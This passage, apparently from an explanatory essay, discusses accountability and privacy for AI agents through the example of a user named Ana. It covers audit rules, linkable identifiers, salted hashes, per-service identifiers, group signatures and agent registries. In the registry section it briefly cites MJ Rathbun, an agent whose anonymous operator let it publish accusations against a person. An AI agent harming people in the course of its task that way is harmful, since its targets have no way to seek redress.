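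Financial law is closer to Ana's case. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, as examples of rules requiring companies to be able to attribute, authorize and audit transactions. But payment records may leave out what Ana's agent told the agency.

Guidance written for agents goes further but isn't binding. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved, define points at which a human must approve an action, and give agents their own identities. In the United States, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a project in 2026 on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take this as a sign that official American standards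 are coming.

### What joined records reveal

The identifiers that let an investigator join records about one purchase can also join records about one person. Suppose Ana's agent uses the same user number everywhere:

| Service | Its record for `user-4471` |
|---|---|
| A clinic | Asked about treatment for a heart condition |
| A job site | Applied for a post in Lisbon |
| The booking agency | Wants to fly to Lisbon on a working day and return that night |

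Each of the three services has a record of one fact about Ana. Anyone who obtained all three records could infer that she was secretly looking for a new job and had a condition she might not want a new employer to know about.

Intent records make this worse because they contain people's reasons. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told their agent, which might include a medical condition, a budget and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Companies have long profiled people from their browsing, but they have had to guess at the purpose, which an agent's instructions may state outright.

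Audit records can also protect privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an assistant that sends a user's address to a delivery company. Without records, the user may not be able to find out who received it.

### Hiding the details until someone needs them

A service can store a hash of Ana's request instead of the text. But a hash of a short or predictable text is easy to reverse by guessing. If Ana's limit is a whole number of euros up to 10,000, there are only 10,000 possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second. Adding a long random value, `r`, prevents this:

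```
H(r || "max 300 EUR")
```

Ana's assistant keeps `r` and the text and reveals both in a dispute. If it loses `r`, the hash proves nothing about her limit.

The assistant could also give each service a different identifier, computed from a secret key, `k`, that only the assistant holds for Ana:

```
ID at the clinic   = MAC(k, "clinic.example")
ID at the job site = MAC(k, "jobs.example")
```

The two services can't tell from these identifiers that they are dealing with the same person. An investigator can still join records about a single job using a trace identifier that the assistant creates for that job and never reuses. Separate identifiers are less effective at preventing services from linking Ana's records when she books flights, because the airline needs the passenger's name, and they fail wherever she gives both services the same email address or card number. An agent's signing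 key can also identify her if she runs her own agent with its own key, because every site can recognise that key. If a large company's agents all sign with the company's key, the signature doesn't distinguish her from other customers.

Ana's assistant could encrypt her conversation with the auditor's public key, so that whoever stores the file can't read it. This would make the auditor an attractive target for thieves. Splitting the secret key between two organisations, so that neither can read the file alone, reduces that risk but slows investigations. Ana should also keep a readable copy, or she would need the auditor's help to see her own request.

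Finally, Ana could act under a pseudonym that can be traced to her only through a legal process. Car number plates work roughly like this, since any witness can note the number but normally only the authorities can look up the owner. An issuer would check Ana's identity, give her agent a credential without her name, and reveal the name only after a court order. A cryptographic method called a *group signature* has a similar effect. Anyone can verify that some member of a group signed a message, but only a designated authority can find out which member.

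The protection depends on who controls the opening. A government could pressure the issuer, or a thief could steal its list of names. Abuse would at least be easier to discover if every opening were recorded in a tamper-evident log and Ana were told about it once telling her no longer endangered an investigation.

### Whether every agent should lead to a named person

Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties each AI agent to one or more identified people or companies. They argue that without one, courts can't find the responsible party at the speed and scale at which agents act. They also worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. The agent MJ Rathbun is a good example of the problem because its operator stayed anonymous.

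People have ordinary reasons to keep their names out of an agent's records. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because of a disability, to look for affordable housing or to manage an illness. A journalist's source or a critic of a government may face much greater danger if identified. If every agent had to carry its user's name, these people would lose the privacy they often have when they browse a website or pay in cash.

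A registry would also be least effective against criminals, the main people it is meant to catch. They can run an openly available model on a private computer and register under a stolen identity, or not register at all. Services could refuse unregistered agents, but that would also shut out honest people who have a reason to stay anonymous.

The amount of identification required should depend on what the agent can do to others. An agent that reads a public timetable doesn't need to identify its user. For a purchase, proof of payment and of authority is usually enough. The operator could also accept responsibility in the user's place, as a car rental company might pay a parking fine and then recover it from the driver. The agency could then claim against the operator without learning who Ana is.

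Agents that publish accusations or change other people's systems are a harder case because they can do serious harm that a refund won't repair. For their operators, a pseudonym that a court can unmask seems better than a public name or complete anonymity. It would have given MJ Rathbun's target a way to reach the operator, but a powerful person could also use the process to expose a critic whose accusations were true. Courts would therefore need to require evidence of serious wrongdoing before unmasking an operator, and to let the operator contest the request without first revealing their name.
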